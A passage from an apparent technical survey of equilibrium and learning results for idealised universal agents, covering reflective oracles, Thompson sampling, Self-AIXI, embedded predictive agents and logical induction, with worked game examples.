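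Equilibrium policies can also be obtained without the reflective oracle. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* proves that its game has an exact sequential equilibrium by taking a limit of equilibria of ever longer finite versions of the game. The proof establishes only that the equilibrium exists. But for games in which everyone sees every move, a backtracking search through approximate policies for longer and longer stretches of play, like the search for the oracle, would converge to an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium. The advantage of the oracle is that the same one works for every game and every program, so agents can also use it to reason about opponents whose programs they do not know.

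## 2016 to 2025: equilibrium among players who must learn the game

The equilibrium programs of the last section contain the text of the game and of every other player's program. Players who lack this information have to start from beliefs and learn. With a reflective oracle, their beliefs can give weight to every policy that any player might use, including the best replies to those same beliefs. Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem this way in 2016, and Wyeth and colleagues later supplied missing parts of the proof. Bayesian reasoning is then enough to bring repeated play close to an equilibrium if the players know the game, but players who do not know it also have to explore.

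### A mixture of all policies that is itself one of them

A fixed reflective oracle completes every program that may call it into a policy, so a list of all such programs is also a list of these policies. Ordinary programs that always produce a move cannot be listed this way. The class of oracle-completed policies contains every computable policy and the equilibrium policies from the last section.

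A player who does not know its opponent's policy can use a weighted mixture of all the policies on the list as its belief. The best replies to this belief are in the class only if programs with the oracle can compute the mixture's forecasts. They can do this easily if the weights are estimable and add up to 1, as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on do. With these weights, the first twenty policies carry all but about a millionth of the total, and a program that needs more precision can include more policies.

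The weights in AIXI's mixture are harder to handle. They add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. The forecast for the next action is the weighted probability of the history and the action together, divided by that of the history alone. This ratio may rise or fall as the approximations improve. The oracle can only complete the output distribution of a program, and it is unclear whether any program outputs actions with these probabilities.

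Wyeth and colleagues get around this with a program Q that uses its own completed probabilities as the denominator. Given a history, Q takes four steps:

1. It obtains its own text, which Kleene's theorem allows.
2. It queries the oracle about Q's behavior in earlier rounds and finds, by binary search, the completed probability q of the actions taken so far.
3. For each policy π on the list, it multiplies π's weight by the probability that π would have taken the actions so far and then action a. It adds up these products and divides the total by q.
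4. It outputs a with the resulting probability.

Q can estimate q to any precision, so it can approximate the fraction in step 3 from below, which is enough to sample from it. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, Q sometimes runs forever, and the oracle completes it. Step 2 is not circular, because it concerns only shorter histories and Q never runs itself.

Suppose the list had only two policies, "always heads" and "toss a fair coin", each with weight ¼. In round 1, Q outputs heads with probability ¼ + ⅛ = ⅜ and tails with probability ⅛. If the oracle divides the missing ½ equally, the completed probability of heads is ⅝. If the player then plays heads, Q outputs heads in round 2 with probability (¼ + 1/16) / ⅝ = ½. The completed policy therefore gives two heads in a row a probability of at least ⅝ × ½ = 5/16, which is the weighted sum of the two policies' probabilities for that outcome.

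The same cancellation works in general. If ζ is the completed policy and w(π) is the weight of π, then

ζ(actions) ≥ w(π) · π(actions)

for every policy π in the class and every sequence of actions, given the percepts. In this sense ζ dominates the class to which it belongs. Leike and colleagues had used the same device for a mixture of environments, without writing out the self-referential program.

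A player can now believe that each opponent follows ζ. Together with a computable game, this belief forms an environment whose probabilities a program with the oracle can estimate, so the one-query policy of the last section is a best reply to it. That policy is itself a program with the oracle, so it is on the list and has some weight in every other player's ζ. If all players choose their policies this way, each player's belief gives some weight to the policies the others actually follow, as the grain of truth problem requires.

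Domination also ensures that the player learns to predict any opponent in the class, by the merging argument behind Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

### Repeated games with known rules

Suppose finitely many players repeat a computable game, know their own payoffs and see all actions. Each believes its opponents follow ζ and plays the best reply that the oracle provides. Wyeth and colleagues prove that these players satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's absolute continuity condition. So for every ε > 0, with probability 1 there is a round after which play stays within ε of the play of some ε-Nash equilibrium.

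In matching pennies, both players end up tossing nearly fair coins, although a Bayesian player never needs to randomize for its own benefit. Wyeth and colleagues note this for discount factors close to 0, but a short calculation extends it to every discount factor γ. Suppose player 1 plays heads with probability ½ + d. Player 2 can secure ½ + (1 − γ)d by playing tails now and tossing fair coins afterwards, while player 1 can secure ½ by tossing fair coins throughout. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player's value is within ε of what it can secure. The two values sum to 1, so (1 − γ)d is at most 2ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, player 1's chance of heads is at most 0.02 above ½ and, by the same argument with heads and tails swapped, at most 0.02 below it.

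Leike and colleagues had claimed a similar result in their 2016 paper. They wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem "immediately implies" that each Bayesian player's policy eventually becomes and remains an ε-best response, provided that every player knows the game and knows that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues point out that the 2016 paper neither proved this nor constructed the necessary class of policies. They also drop the requirement that players know the others are Bayesian. A player only needs beliefs that give weight to what the others do, whatever their reasons.

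The 2016 claim is also too strong as written, because a player's policy can remain a poor response even when play resembles an equilibrium. In the earlier repeated Prisoner's Dilemma example, two players who expect defection may defect forever and never learn that the other would have rewarded cooperation. This can happen even if both priors give positive weight to every policy in the class. Wyeth and colleagues' theorem allows for this case because it describes only the course of play.

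### How the class escapes the impossibility theorems

Nachbar's theorem shows that no set of policies can satisfy learnability, caution, symmetry, purity and consistency together. The oracle's class satisfies all of these except purity. Domination gives learnability, and the best replies give consistency. Caution and symmetry hold because a program with the oracle can carry out any computable change to a policy, such as swapping heads and tails.

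Wyeth and colleagues show by counterexample that purity, which requires a suitable deterministic counterpart for each randomizing policy, fails. In round t, their policy asks the oracle whether the t-th program on the list is more likely to play heads than tails after the current history, then plays the opposite of the answer. If the t-th program is a deterministic policy, its move in round t has probability 0 under the counterexample policy. This is true of every deterministic policy in the class, so none can be the counterpart.

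In matching pennies, no deterministic policy in the class can be a best reply to player 1's belief, because the class also contains the policy's evil twin, which plays the opposite of whatever player 1 plays. Every best reply in the class must therefore randomize after some histories. The twin of a randomizing policy is much less dangerous, because it receives its own independent answers from the oracle and so cannot reliably play the opposite of player 1's move.

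To randomize, however, player 1 must be exactly indifferent between actions, and Foster and Young showed that this has probability zero if payoffs come from a continuous distribution. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their games are computable, so there are only countably many of them, and a continuous distribution gives any countable set of payoffs probability zero. Foster and Young's theorem therefore does not apply to any particular computable game. The oracle can also produce the required ties, because the mixture ζ includes programs that never answer, and the oracle chooses how to complete them. This influences ζ's forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value.

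Foster and Young's counting argument still limits how soon play can come close to equilibrium. Suppose short-sighted versions of player 1 share a prior but have different payoffs, so that each is indifferent at a different forecast. In matching pennies, there are 4ᵗ⁻¹ possible histories before round t, and each produces one forecast, which makes at most one version indifferent. If there are a trillion versions, most of them are never indifferent in the first 20 rounds and so cannot randomize in any of them. The convergence theorem applies to every version, but it cannot guarantee a common date by which all of them are close to equilibrium.

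### Players who do not know the game

A player may also not know the rules, its opponents' payoffs or even that it has opponents. Its beliefs must then cover whole environments, so its list of hypotheses contains every program with access to the oracle that produces percepts, each again completed so that it always answers. If the game and the other players' policies are programs with access to the oracle, the player's subjective environment is on this list. A Bayesian player therefore still has a grain of truth, and it learns to predict the rewards of the policy it actually follows.

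A Bayesian player that does not know what game it is playing may never learn to play well. Leike and colleagues show this with two such players in matching pennies. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever and player 2 always plays heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three. With a discount factor of 0.9, player 1 could always raise its value by at least 0.29 by playing only heads, and player 2 could always raise its own by at least 0.63 by playing the opposite of player 1's pattern.

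Each player stays with its policy because of what Leike and Hutter had called a dogmatic prior. One for player 2 can be built from any prior by adding a copy of each environment that behaves like the original as long as player 2 plays heads, but gives reward 0 forever after the first tails. Each copy has 100 times the weight of its original. As long as player 2 plays heads, copy and original make the same predictions, so no observation changes this ratio. Player 2 therefore always expects a value of at most 1/101 from playing tails. Always playing heads earns it about a third of the available reward, so it never tries tails. If early rounds look worse than that, a larger factor has the same effect.

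The players fear a punishment for switching sides that does not exist in matching pennies. A player who knew the rules could not have this fear, because choosing by coin toss wins half the time against any opponent. Leike and colleagues conclude that no meaningful convergence theorem holds for Bayesian players in unknown games unless one restricts their priors.

### Thompson sampling

The remedy is Thompson sampling, which the statistician William Thompson proposed in 1933 for choosing between uncertain treatments. The player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and follows an optimal policy for that environment over one effective horizon. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 1% cut-off, a stretch lasts 44 rounds. The cut-off shrinks towards zero over time, so the stretches become longer.

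This overcomes the dogmatic prior. Suppose player 2 has worked out player 1's pattern and is unsure only whether tails leads to disaster. The chance of drawing the harmless original is 1/101, so with stretches of 44 rounds, player 2 first plays tails after about 4,400 rounds on average. Once it wins a round with tails, it can rule out all the copies that predicted endless zeros.

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. This means that the expected difference between the optimal value and the value of the player's policy tends to zero. So, for every ε > 0, the probability that the policy's value falls short of the optimum by more than ε also tends to zero.

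The proof starts from the fact that Bayesian beliefs eventually predict the consequences of the player's own behavior. After enough rounds, the true environment and any other environment that the player is still likely to draw make almost the same predictions about what happens under Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling has some chance of following each likely environment's optimal policy. If an environment has weight 0.1, the player draws it twice in a row with probability 0.01 and then follows its optimal policy for two full stretches. If two environments' predictions about Thompson sampling differ by at most 0.0001, their predictions about that policy can differ by at most 0.01. Two draws are necessary because the effective horizon at a point within one stretch can extend into the next.

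The optimal policy for the true environment therefore has nearly the same value in the drawn environment. The optimal policy for the drawn environment does at least as well there, and its value is nearly the same in the true environment. So a player who follows it loses little value compared with playing optimally in the true environment.

The theorem does not guarantee that the bad stretches ever end. For example, the draws could be independent, with a 1/n chance of a bad draw in the n-th stretch. This chance tends to zero, but the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … is infinite, so bad draws continue forever. The theorem also gives no rate at which the shortfall disappears, and according to the paper, such rates are probably impossible for classes this large.

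### What exploration can cost

Asymptotic optimality compares a policy with the best that is still possible after the history so far, so a player who has ruined its prospects can satisfy it easily. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose player 1 thinks it equally likely that player 2 always cooperates or that player 2 follows the policy π∞, which cooperates only until player 1 defects. The two policies behave identically until player 1 defects, so player 1 can't tell them apart by cooperating.

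With discount factor 0.9, defecting has value 4 against the first opponent and 1.3 against the second, or 2.65 on average. Cooperating has value 3 against both, so a Bayesian player cooperates forever. A Thompson-sampling player defects whenever it draws the harmless opponent, which happens half the time, so it almost surely defects eventually. The table shows what each player earns per round in the long run.

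| Opponent | Bayesian player | Thompson-sampling player |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3, though 4 is available | 4 |
| π∞ | 3 | 1, the most still available |

Only the Thompson-sampling player is asymptotically optimal against both opponents, yet against π∞ it loses two thirds of its reward. Ruling out such losses requires assuming that the environment lets a player recover from its mistakes. Under this assumption and some conditions on the discounting, Thompson sampling provably has sublinear regret, which means that its average loss per round, compared with a player who knew the environment from the start, tends to zero. No policy can guarantee sublinear regret without recoverability.

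Leike explains why theorists still use the criterion. A common alternative is Pareto optimality, which requires only that no other policy do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He proves that every policy meets this requirement in the class of all computable environments, so it rules none out. Bayes-optimality depends on the prior, and the dogmatic players show that even a poor policy can be Bayes-optimal under a bad prior.

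### One set of policies for every computable game

The single-player result extends to many players because each player's subjective environment is on the list, so a Thompson-sampling player's expected shortfall in it tends to zero. If all players use Thompson sampling, then for every ε > 0 the probability that all their policies are ε-best responses tends to 1. This holds in every game that a program with the oracle can generate, including games that never repeat and games in which players see only part of what happens.

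These policies are limit computable when they use the oracle that the 2016 search approaches. A single fixed set of them converges to ε-Nash equilibria in every computable game with the given actions and percepts, whereas the equilibrium policies in the last section were built separately for each game from its description. The players therefore need not be told whether they are playing matching pennies or the Prisoner's Dilemma.

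| | Known repeated game | Unknown game |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Bayes-optimal | Thompson sampling |
| Beliefs cover | the opponents' policies | whole environments |
| Players see | all actions | their own percepts |
| Result | with probability 1, play eventually stays close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium | the probability that the policies are ε-best responses tends to 1 |

The theorem requires the Thompson-sampling policies to be programs with the oracle, since otherwise the players' environments would not be on the list. A policy must give action probabilities for each history, but Thompson sampling also depends on which environment the player has drawn, and the history does not record this. Wyeth and colleagues therefore calculate how likely each draw is, given the player's own actions since the stretch began. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and it is optimal to always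 play heads in one and always play tails in the other. The policy plays heads with probability ½ in the first round of a stretch, and repeats that round's move for the rest of the stretch.

This calculation needs a prior that is estimable and sums to 1. The 2016 paper allowed AIXI's weights, which sum to less than 1, and noted that the shortfall was unimportant. That is correct for a Bayesian player, because the oracle can complete the mixture. But a Thompson-sampling player has to draw an environment, and if the weights sum to less than 1, the draw will with some probability never produce an environment. Wyeth and colleagues considered having the oracle complete each weight separately, but could not show that the completed weights would sum to 1.

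A prior can meet the stricter requirement and lose little. If every string of ℓ bits counts as a program, each can have weight 2^(−ℓ)/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)). The 2^ℓ programs of that length then have a total weight of 1/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)), and these totals sum to 1 over all lengths. This prior still favors short programs. It loses only the extra weight that AIXI's prior gives to long programs with short descriptions.

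These equilibria are generally not subgame perfect, because the players' policies need not be good replies after histories that play never reaches. If the first move of a game leads to one of two separate branches, players in one branch never learn about the other. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable for players who do not know the game.

Second, the guarantee covers opponents whose policies are in the oracle's class, which lies strictly between the computable and the limit-computable policies. It does not cover the limit-computable opponent in matching pennies whose nth move depends on whether the nth program halts, because no program can use this oracle to decide which programs halt.

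### Why no computable policy can do the same

An ordinary program cannot replace these policies, even if it can make random choices and has no time limit on each move. This follows from a diagonal argument like the one against a computable AIXI. Let π be any estimable policy with two actions, heads and tails. Consider a game that, after each history, estimates the probability that π plays heads to within 0.01. If the estimate is at most ½, heads earns a reward of 1 and tails earns 0. Otherwise, the rewards are swapped.

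The game is computable because π is estimable. In every round, π chooses the rewarded action with probability at most 0.51, so its value never exceeds 0.51. A player who always chose that action would have value 1, so π is at least 0.49 short of a best response after every history. With several players, the same construction applies to each player separately, so no set of computable policies converges to ε-Nash equilibria in every computable game if ε is below 0.49.

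Two players who always toss fair coins are in equilibrium in matching pennies, but in a game that gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, each loses half the available reward on average, forever. More sophisticated programs can learn to play heads in that game, but each fails in some other game.

The argument also applies to any computable rule for stopping a limit computation. Suppose a player runs the search for the oracle for 2ᵗ steps in round t, rescales the guesses if necessary and acts on them. Its actual policy is then estimable, so some computable game keeps it at least 0.49 short of optimal forever, while the limit policy converges to optimal play in that game. A longer search avoids this shortfall but falls short in another game. Choosing the number of steps at random does not help, because the resulting policy is still estimable.

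The bad game must simulate the player, so it generally takes at least as much computation as the player does. The argument therefore does not rule out a program that learns to play well in all games much simpler than itself. Fortnow and Whang's strategy for beating polynomial-time opponents in matching pennies is an example.

Brand and Dowe (2016), in *The IMP game*, reach a related result for repeated matching pennies. Before play begins, each player draws one deterministic strategy from a probability distribution of their choice over a permitted class. The payoff is the long-run share of rounds won. If the class contains the strategies of all programs that always answer, the game has no Nash equilibrium.

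No pair of distributions over strategies is stable, because each player can almost always beat the other's distribution. Some finite list of programs accounts for 99% of the probability in player 2's distribution, and player 1 can store this list in its own program. That program goes through the list as Fortnow and Whang's strategy does, and loses only finitely many rounds to any program on it. Player 2 can do the same to player 1.

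Brand and Dowe's proof still holds when the programs may use an ordinary oracle, so it also covers deterministic limit-computable strategies. Equilibrium with a reflective oracle therefore requires policies that randomize during play, and limit computability alone is not enough. Tossing a fair coin in every round amounts to drawing from uncountably many deterministic strategies, and no countable class can contain them all.

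The two players' chances become unequal if strategies may run forever and an endless run counts as tails. Brand and Dowe show that player 1, who wins by matching, can then beat every opponent. After d losses, player 1 runs the dth program in a list of all programs and plays whatever that program plays. If the program never answers, neither does player 1, and both moves count as tails. Player 1 therefore loses only finitely many rounds. Player 2 has no such strategy, because it would have to play heads exactly when a program runs forever. A reflective oracle restores the symmetry by assigning definite probabilities of heads and tails even to a program that never answers. Either player's program can find these probabilities by binary search and then copy or swap them.

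## 2023 to 2026: from limit-computable policies to agents that can run

The Thompson-sampling policies of the last section need the oracle's answers, which a program can only approach, and more planning time than any running agent has. Even with the oracle, a player has to consider an enormous number of possible futures before each move. Some researchers have tried to reduce the planning by letting agents predict their own behavior. Others have used only ordinary programs and changed the standard of rationality.

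### Self-AIXI: one step of planning, then self-prediction

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead for good moves and train a neural network to predict the moves that the search selects, so that the next search starts from better guesses. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to a theoretical universal agent called Self-AIXI.

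Like AIXI, Self-AIXI represents its belief about the environment as a mixture ξ over possible environments, which it updates on its percepts. It also has a belief about which policy it is following. This is a mixture ζ over policies, which it updates on its own actions. Before each move, it estimates how much reward would follow each action if it behaved as ζ predicts from then on, and takes the action with the highest estimate.

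AIXI looks for the best action at every future move, while Self-AIXI does so only at the present one, so its estimates take much less computation. A program can estimate an average over futures by letting the two mixtures generate percepts and actions in turn. Since values lie between 0 and 1, 10,000 sampled futures give a standard error of at most 0.005, however far ahead they run. However, no program can compute the mixtures for large classes.

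Each move is at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as what ζ predicted. As ζ learns to expect these small improvements, the next move improves on a better prediction. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's value converges in expectation to AIXI's, in three steps:

1. If Self-AIXI's policy belongs to the class that ζ covers, ζ's predictions of the agent's behavior become accurate, by the merging argument used for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.
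2. The most that the agent could gain by changing a single move therefore falls below any β > 0.
3. Under a further condition with a constant α, the most it could gain by changing all its moves is then at most β/(1 − γ(1 + α)).

With γ = 0.9, the last bound is 10β if α is 0 and 100β if α is 0.1. It fails once 1 + α reaches 1/γ, or about 1.11.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the agent's policy is in its own class. Catt and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave the search for suitable classes to later work.

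The condition in the third step concerns actions the agent does not take. The agent's shortfall after a history is the optimal value minus the value of behaving as ζ predicts. On average, the largest shortfall any next action could lead to must be at most 1 + α times the shortfall the agent's own behavior leads to. A policy that meets this condition is called "sensible off-policy".

An example shows how an agent can fail the condition and remain stuck. Suppose rounds come in pairs. In the first round of each pair, the agent can either take a reward of 0.4 and get nothing in the second round, or climb a ladder for no reward and then press a button in the second round for a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, climbing and pressing is worth 0.9 at the start of the pair.

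Nearly all the weight in ζ is on a policy that never climbs but would press the button if it stood on the ladder. The rest is on policies that climb exactly once, in some particular pair, and 70% of that weight is on policies that then fail to press. Climbing would rule out the first policy, so the agent expects that if it climbed, it would press with a probability of only 30%. That makes climbing worth 0.27 to the agent, so it takes the 0.4 every time.

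This agent's policy is in its class, and it predicts its own behavior almost perfectly. Yet its value at the start of each pair is about 0.21, when 0.47 is achievable. Its shortfall after climbing would be about 1.30 times its shortfall after staying on the ground, which exceeds the permitted 1.11. The weights act as a dogmatic prior about the agent itself. The agent would press the button if it were on the ladder, but it never climbs, so it never learns this.

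Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets the condition except in some exotic classes of environments. In the example, the agent knows its environment, which is simple, so the conjecture would also need to restrict the agent's beliefs about itself.

So far, the theorem concerns values calculated under the agent's own beliefs, ξ. To show that Self-AIXI and AIXI do equally well in the true environment, Catt and colleagues need a third assumption, that ξ would also predict accurately what happens if AIXI's policy took over. Even then, Self-AIXI only becomes as good as AIXI, which may itself explore too little.

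### What the reflective oracle adds

Wyeth and colleagues closed the first gap. They let ζ be the dominant mixture over all policies that programs with a reflective oracle can carry out. If the same oracle can also estimate ξ's probabilities, it can estimate the value of each action followed by ζ's predicted behavior. The agent uses oracle queries to compare the actions, as an optimal planner does. A program with the oracle can therefore carry out the agent's policy, so the mixture includes it.

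The result has two versions. In the first, only the policies use the oracle, and the environment mixture must be estimable by ordinary computation. No program can list all environments with estimable probabilities, so this version cannot cover all of them at once. In the second, policies and environments share one oracle, which removes the restriction.

Wyeth and colleagues call the off-policy condition "technical and slightly unnatural" and note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments. Placing the policy in its own class also does not establish the third assumption, about what would happen under AIXI's policy.

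Wyeth and colleagues also found a mistake in one of the original paper's equations, which weights the policies in ζ by their probabilities before the action being evaluated. In the ladder example, almost all the weight before the agent climbs is on a policy that would press the button, so the equation would give climbing a value of nearly 0.9 and the agent would climb. The intended calculation first treats climbing as evidence about which policy the agent is following. Wyeth and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal decision theory and evidential decision theory, in which the agent also considers what its action reveals.

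### A version that ran

Catt and colleagues tested the idea by modifying Veness and co-authors' working approximation of AIXI. That program learns a model of its environment with context tree weighting, a fast way to average over many models that each predict the next symbol from a limited number of recent symbols. It chooses actions by simulating possible futures.

In the original program, MC-AIXI, the agent's later moves in these simulations are random. In the new one, MC-Self-AIXI, a second context tree learns from the agent's past actions to predict these later moves. Each program ran once on each of five small tasks, for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per decision. Both also took random actions with a probability that started at 20% and shrank towards zero. The table gives the average reward per step over the last 2,000 steps.

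| Task | MC-AIXI | MC-Self-AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Self-prediction helped in the first three tasks and made no significant difference in the other two. Each task was run only once, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain. Catt and colleagues say the original program can also reach optimal performance in those three tasks with more data and computing time.

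The experiment tests a more modest idea than Self-AIXI, because MC-Self-AIXI still plans and uses self-prediction only to make its simulations more realistic. Its policy is not guaranteed to be among the short-memory policies that its context tree can represent. In the two tasks with an opponent, poker and rock-paper-scissors, the opponent follows fixed rules, so the program never faces another agent that is learning about it.

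### Agents that include themselves in the world

Self-AIXI learns about itself from its actions and, separately, about the world from its percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, written mostly by researchers at Google, combines the two kinds of learning. Each hypothesis is a "universe", a rule that generates both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's belief ρ is a mixture of universes, and Bayes' rule updates it after every action and every percept.

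An agent's own action can then be evidence about other agents. If it may be playing against a copy of itself, its choice to cooperate is evidence that the other player is cooperating too. The paper calls a policy an embedded best response if it maximizes expected reward when the agent takes this evidence into account. Players with a reflective oracle ignore this evidence and defect against their copies in a one-shot game.

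To evaluate an action this way, the agent needs the probability of each percept given that action, which is undefined if ρ gives the action probability zero. The theory therefore requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ gives every history and every next action positive probability. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough to meet this requirement.

The paper's main example is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which two identical agents do not know that they are identical. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round, so neither cooperates in order to be rewarded later. Each assigns a prior probability α to the other being an exact copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy was drawn independently from the same distribution.

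Cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1 if the other player is a copy of the agent, but if the other player is independent, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting, whatever that player does. The agent therefore cooperates exactly when it believes the other player is more likely than not to be a copy.

At first it does not, so both agents defect. But each round in which they make the same move is evidence for the copy hypothesis, since independent players would sometimes differ. Suppose that α is 1% and that a policy drawn from the prior defects throughout the first k rounds of mutual defection with probability 0.005 + 0.995 × 2⁻ᵏ. The probability of a copy then rises to 13% after four rounds, 44% after seven and 53% after eight, so both agents cooperate from the ninth round on.

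If α is only 0.4%, the agents defect forever. Policies that always defect have a total weight of 0.5% in the prior, and two such policies always make the same moves, as copies do. The probability of a copy therefore never rises above about 45%, however long the agents play.

An opponent that isn't a copy can exploit such an agent, but only once in this example. If the opponent defects in the ninth round, the two moves differ. This rules out the copy hypothesis, so the agent defects from then on.

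### How much the new equilibrium explains

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, players are in an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium if each policy is an embedded best response to that player's beliefs and each player's forecasts are within ε of the true probabilities of play. The paper proves that embedded agents come to play such equilibria in infinitely repeated games, assuming they see all actions, know their own payoffs, and have beliefs with a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty.

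This equilibrium has weaker requirements than a Nash equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma qualifies if each player believes the other will make the same choice it does. Since both always cooperate, they never test their beliefs about defection. Mutual defection also qualifies, so the theorem does not determine whether agents will cooperate. In the example, that depends on α.

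A second notion, the embedded equilibrium, replaces these private beliefs with a probability distribution that all players know. The distribution describes how the agents may be related, for example because they share genes or a designer makes them play against themselves. Players use it to judge what would happen if they departed from their policies. With the payoffs above, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium if a player who defected would face another defector with probability at least ½. The distribution has to come from outside the theory.

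The paper suggests that simplicity favors a large α. If one agent's program takes 1,000 bits, describing the agents takes about 1,000 bits in a universe with two copies of that agent and about 2,000 bits in a universe with two different agents of that size. A prior based on description length therefore gives the first universe about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the second.

But this compares a copy with only one alternative. There are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ other agents of the same length, and their combined weight offsets the copy's advantage. α then depends roughly on the number of bits needed to write "the second agent is the same as the first". If this takes 10 bits, α is around 0.1%. Whether the agents cooperate then depends on how briefly the same language can describe a policy that always defects. A simplicity prior therefore allows for copies but does not by itself imply cooperation.

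The case for prediction is stronger. The paper proves that if universes are drawn from the agent's prior, an agent that allows for such links predicts at least as accurately on average as one that has the same separate beliefs about itself and the world but ignores the links. The first agent may still do worse in an individual universe.

The guarantee is weaker in games where agents see only part of what happens or do not know how rewards arise. In these games, play approaches a subjective correlated embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's private history acts as a signal correlated with the others' histories. Agents can still avoid an action forever because they wrongly expect it to be disastrous.

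### Making room for the agent in its own beliefs

The copies in the example need no oracle, because they end up either always defecting or switching once to cooperation, and both policies are simple enough to be in their class. In general, the class must contain a universe in which an agent reasons with that same class, and a class of ordinary programs contains no such universe. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses joint AIXI, which uses one Solomonoff mixture to predict its actions and percepts together and comes from a separate paper by Wyeth and Hutter. Joint AIXI's behavior lies outside its own class, and the agent fails to learn from certain sequences.

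The Google-led paper offers two solutions. The first applies the reflective oracle to whole universes. The second is a new object, the reflective universal inductor, which the paper proves exists. Unlike the oracle, the inductor is itself a predictor. It covers all computable universes and more, and the programs among its hypotheses may use its predictions. An agent that predicts with it can therefore consider universes in which other agents also use it to predict.

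The paper also defines agents that plan only k steps ahead and rely on self-prediction beyond that. As with Self-AIXI, the self-prediction gradually comes to reflect the agent's planning. Once an agent has learned that it plans k steps ahead, planning another k steps gives it an effective horizon of 2k, and so on. Under additional assumptions, such agents converge to planning with an infinite horizon.

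The work is theoretical and has no experiments section. It relates to existing systems because agents built on large language models also predict sequences of alternating actions and observations. Developers usually start with such a predictor and train it with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the agent's behavior according to how well it worked in the past. The paper proposes that agents should instead use the predictor to anticipate how they and the agents around them will change.

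### Whose oracle?

All multi-player results that rely on a reflective oracle assume that the players use the same one. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to see how anyone could justify it for players in general.

How much harm results when players use different oracles depends on the game. In a one-shot game, each player would play its part of whichever equilibrium its own oracle selects. In two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss, strategies taken from different equilibria always form an equilibrium together, so in matching pennies both players would still toss fair coins. But in the earlier coordination game, where both players want to choose the same side, one oracle may select left and the other right. Both players then get 0, even though each has responded correctly to its own oracle.

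Learning may correct such a mismatch if the game is repeated, because every oracle's class contains the simple policy "always right". But more complicated policies that depend on one oracle may be missing from another oracle's class, and then the convergence theorems do not apply.

Players who approximate the oracle by running the 2016 search need to agree on the order of the queries and candidates and stop at the same point. The search can change its guess whenever it backtracks, so a player who stops after a million steps may act on "left" while another who stops after two million acts on "right".

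Wyeth and colleagues suggest some cases where sharing an oracle is more plausible. A single agent that predicts itself can reasonably use one oracle for its beliefs about itself and the world. They expect the agent's convergence results to hold even if nothing else in the world uses an oracle, as long as the environment is in the oracle's class. More speculatively, they mention members of a common culture and the parts of a single mind. Copies of one program would also run the same search. A culture usually settles only particular questions, such as which side of the road to drive on, whereas a reflective oracle selects an equilibrium for every game and supplies an output for every program that never produces one.

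The reflective universal inductor does not avoid the problem, because the agents it is meant to predict use the same inductor.

Cole Wyeth nevertheless argued in 2025 that reflective AIXI is a good model of an embedded agent because it has an anytime algorithm. An agent inside the world has limited time, but it can run a program that approaches the ideal. Ordinary AIXI also has limit-computable versions, but it can't consider a world that contains another AIXI. The argument is therefore a good reason to prefer reflective AIXI as an ideal, but a weaker reason to expect real agents to resemble it, since no program can calculate how long the algorithm must run to produce a good guess.

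### Agents with limited computing power

Two other theories start with programs that can run and set a standard that such programs can meet. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and co-authors introduced logical induction, a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A program updates these probabilities every day, treating them as prices in an imaginary market. The standard is that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

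The market can price statements about its own prices, such as "the price of this statement on day n is below ½". This statement is true, and so worth buying, if its price that day is below ½; otherwise it is false and worth selling. As n grows, the day-n price of the statement about day n tends to ½, much as a reflective oracle must answer the self-contradicting program L with a fair coin toss. Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees prices at which no trader expects a gain, and the program searches for prices close enough to these.

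Every price is computable, unlike the answers of any reflective oracle, but the prices do not always converge to the truth. If program x runs forever but the axioms cannot prove that it does, the price of "x halts" stays above 0 even in the limit, whereas the simple guessing program from the first section settles on the right answer. Logical induction also covers only beliefs, so an agent that uses it needs a separate rule for choosing actions.

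*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, applies a similar idea to decisions. An agent faces a sequence of decisions and considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends options and predicts a reward. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, and follow those whose recommendations deliver the predicted reward. It can do this by holding an auction among the hypotheses. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that predicts too much reward soon runs out of money.

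Such agents do not need a common oracle when they play one another, but the theory allows them to settle on many outcomes, including mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| | Time to choose a move | Bound on the remaining error | Agreement between agents | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
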